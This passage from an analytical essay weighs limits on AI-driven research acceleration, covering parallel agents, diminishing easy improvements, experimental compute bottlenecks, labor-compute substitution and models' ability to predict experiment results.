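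Jaffe and Sherburn point out that working in parallel also leaves fewer rounds of learning from results. If a thousand agents all start on Monday, none of them can plan its work using what another discovers on Friday.

One reply is that estimates of r already include some of this loss. Human research teams were growing quickly when researchers collected the data, and people duplicate work too. This is only a partial answer, because copies of one model are probably more alike than a thousand people are. A better reply is that laboratories can improve their AI researchers as well as copy them. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute at 53 percent higher total cost. But the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

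Another objection is that AI systems soon exhaust the easy improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts this among the best evidence against acceleration, and notes that many people have observed it informally. Newer models do keep finding improvements for longer. In TasteVal, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. But more than half of the newer model's runs still made no improvement in the last quarter of their budget.

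Compute for experiments may be a more serious limit. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If thinking and coding take half the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half, an infinitely fast AI researcher that needed the same experiments would only double the project's speed.

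How much this matters depends on whether extra research labor can replace the compute used for experiments. If research depends equally on labor and compute in the way economists often assume, a hundred times as much labor makes research ten times as fast with the same compute. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, extra labor eventually adds nothing. Whitfill and Wu's data fit both cases. Labor appears to replace compute easily if the size of a useful experiment stays the same, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

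A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal gets as much from one hour of computing as the expert gets from 2.3 hours, so better judgment can relieve a shortage of compute without new chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn ran every experiment on a single chip, and many questions in frontier research arise only in training runs that use thousands of chips. Choosing small experiments more carefully can show a laboratory how an algorithm behaves at that scale only if small experiments predict the results of large ones.

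An AI system that could predict results accurately would need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. They compared the models' errors with the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one, and with the smallest error that random variation in training allows. The best models were about halfway between the two. Models' predictions are improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier. On the current trend, they would close 90 percent of the gap in about October 2030.

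METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the idea that a shortage of experimental compute is about to stop progress. However, METR isn't confident in its conclusion, and it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Anthropic's supply of compute is also still growing, whereas the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds outside inputs fixed.

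A laboratory could test the limit directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and comparing their progress, using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.
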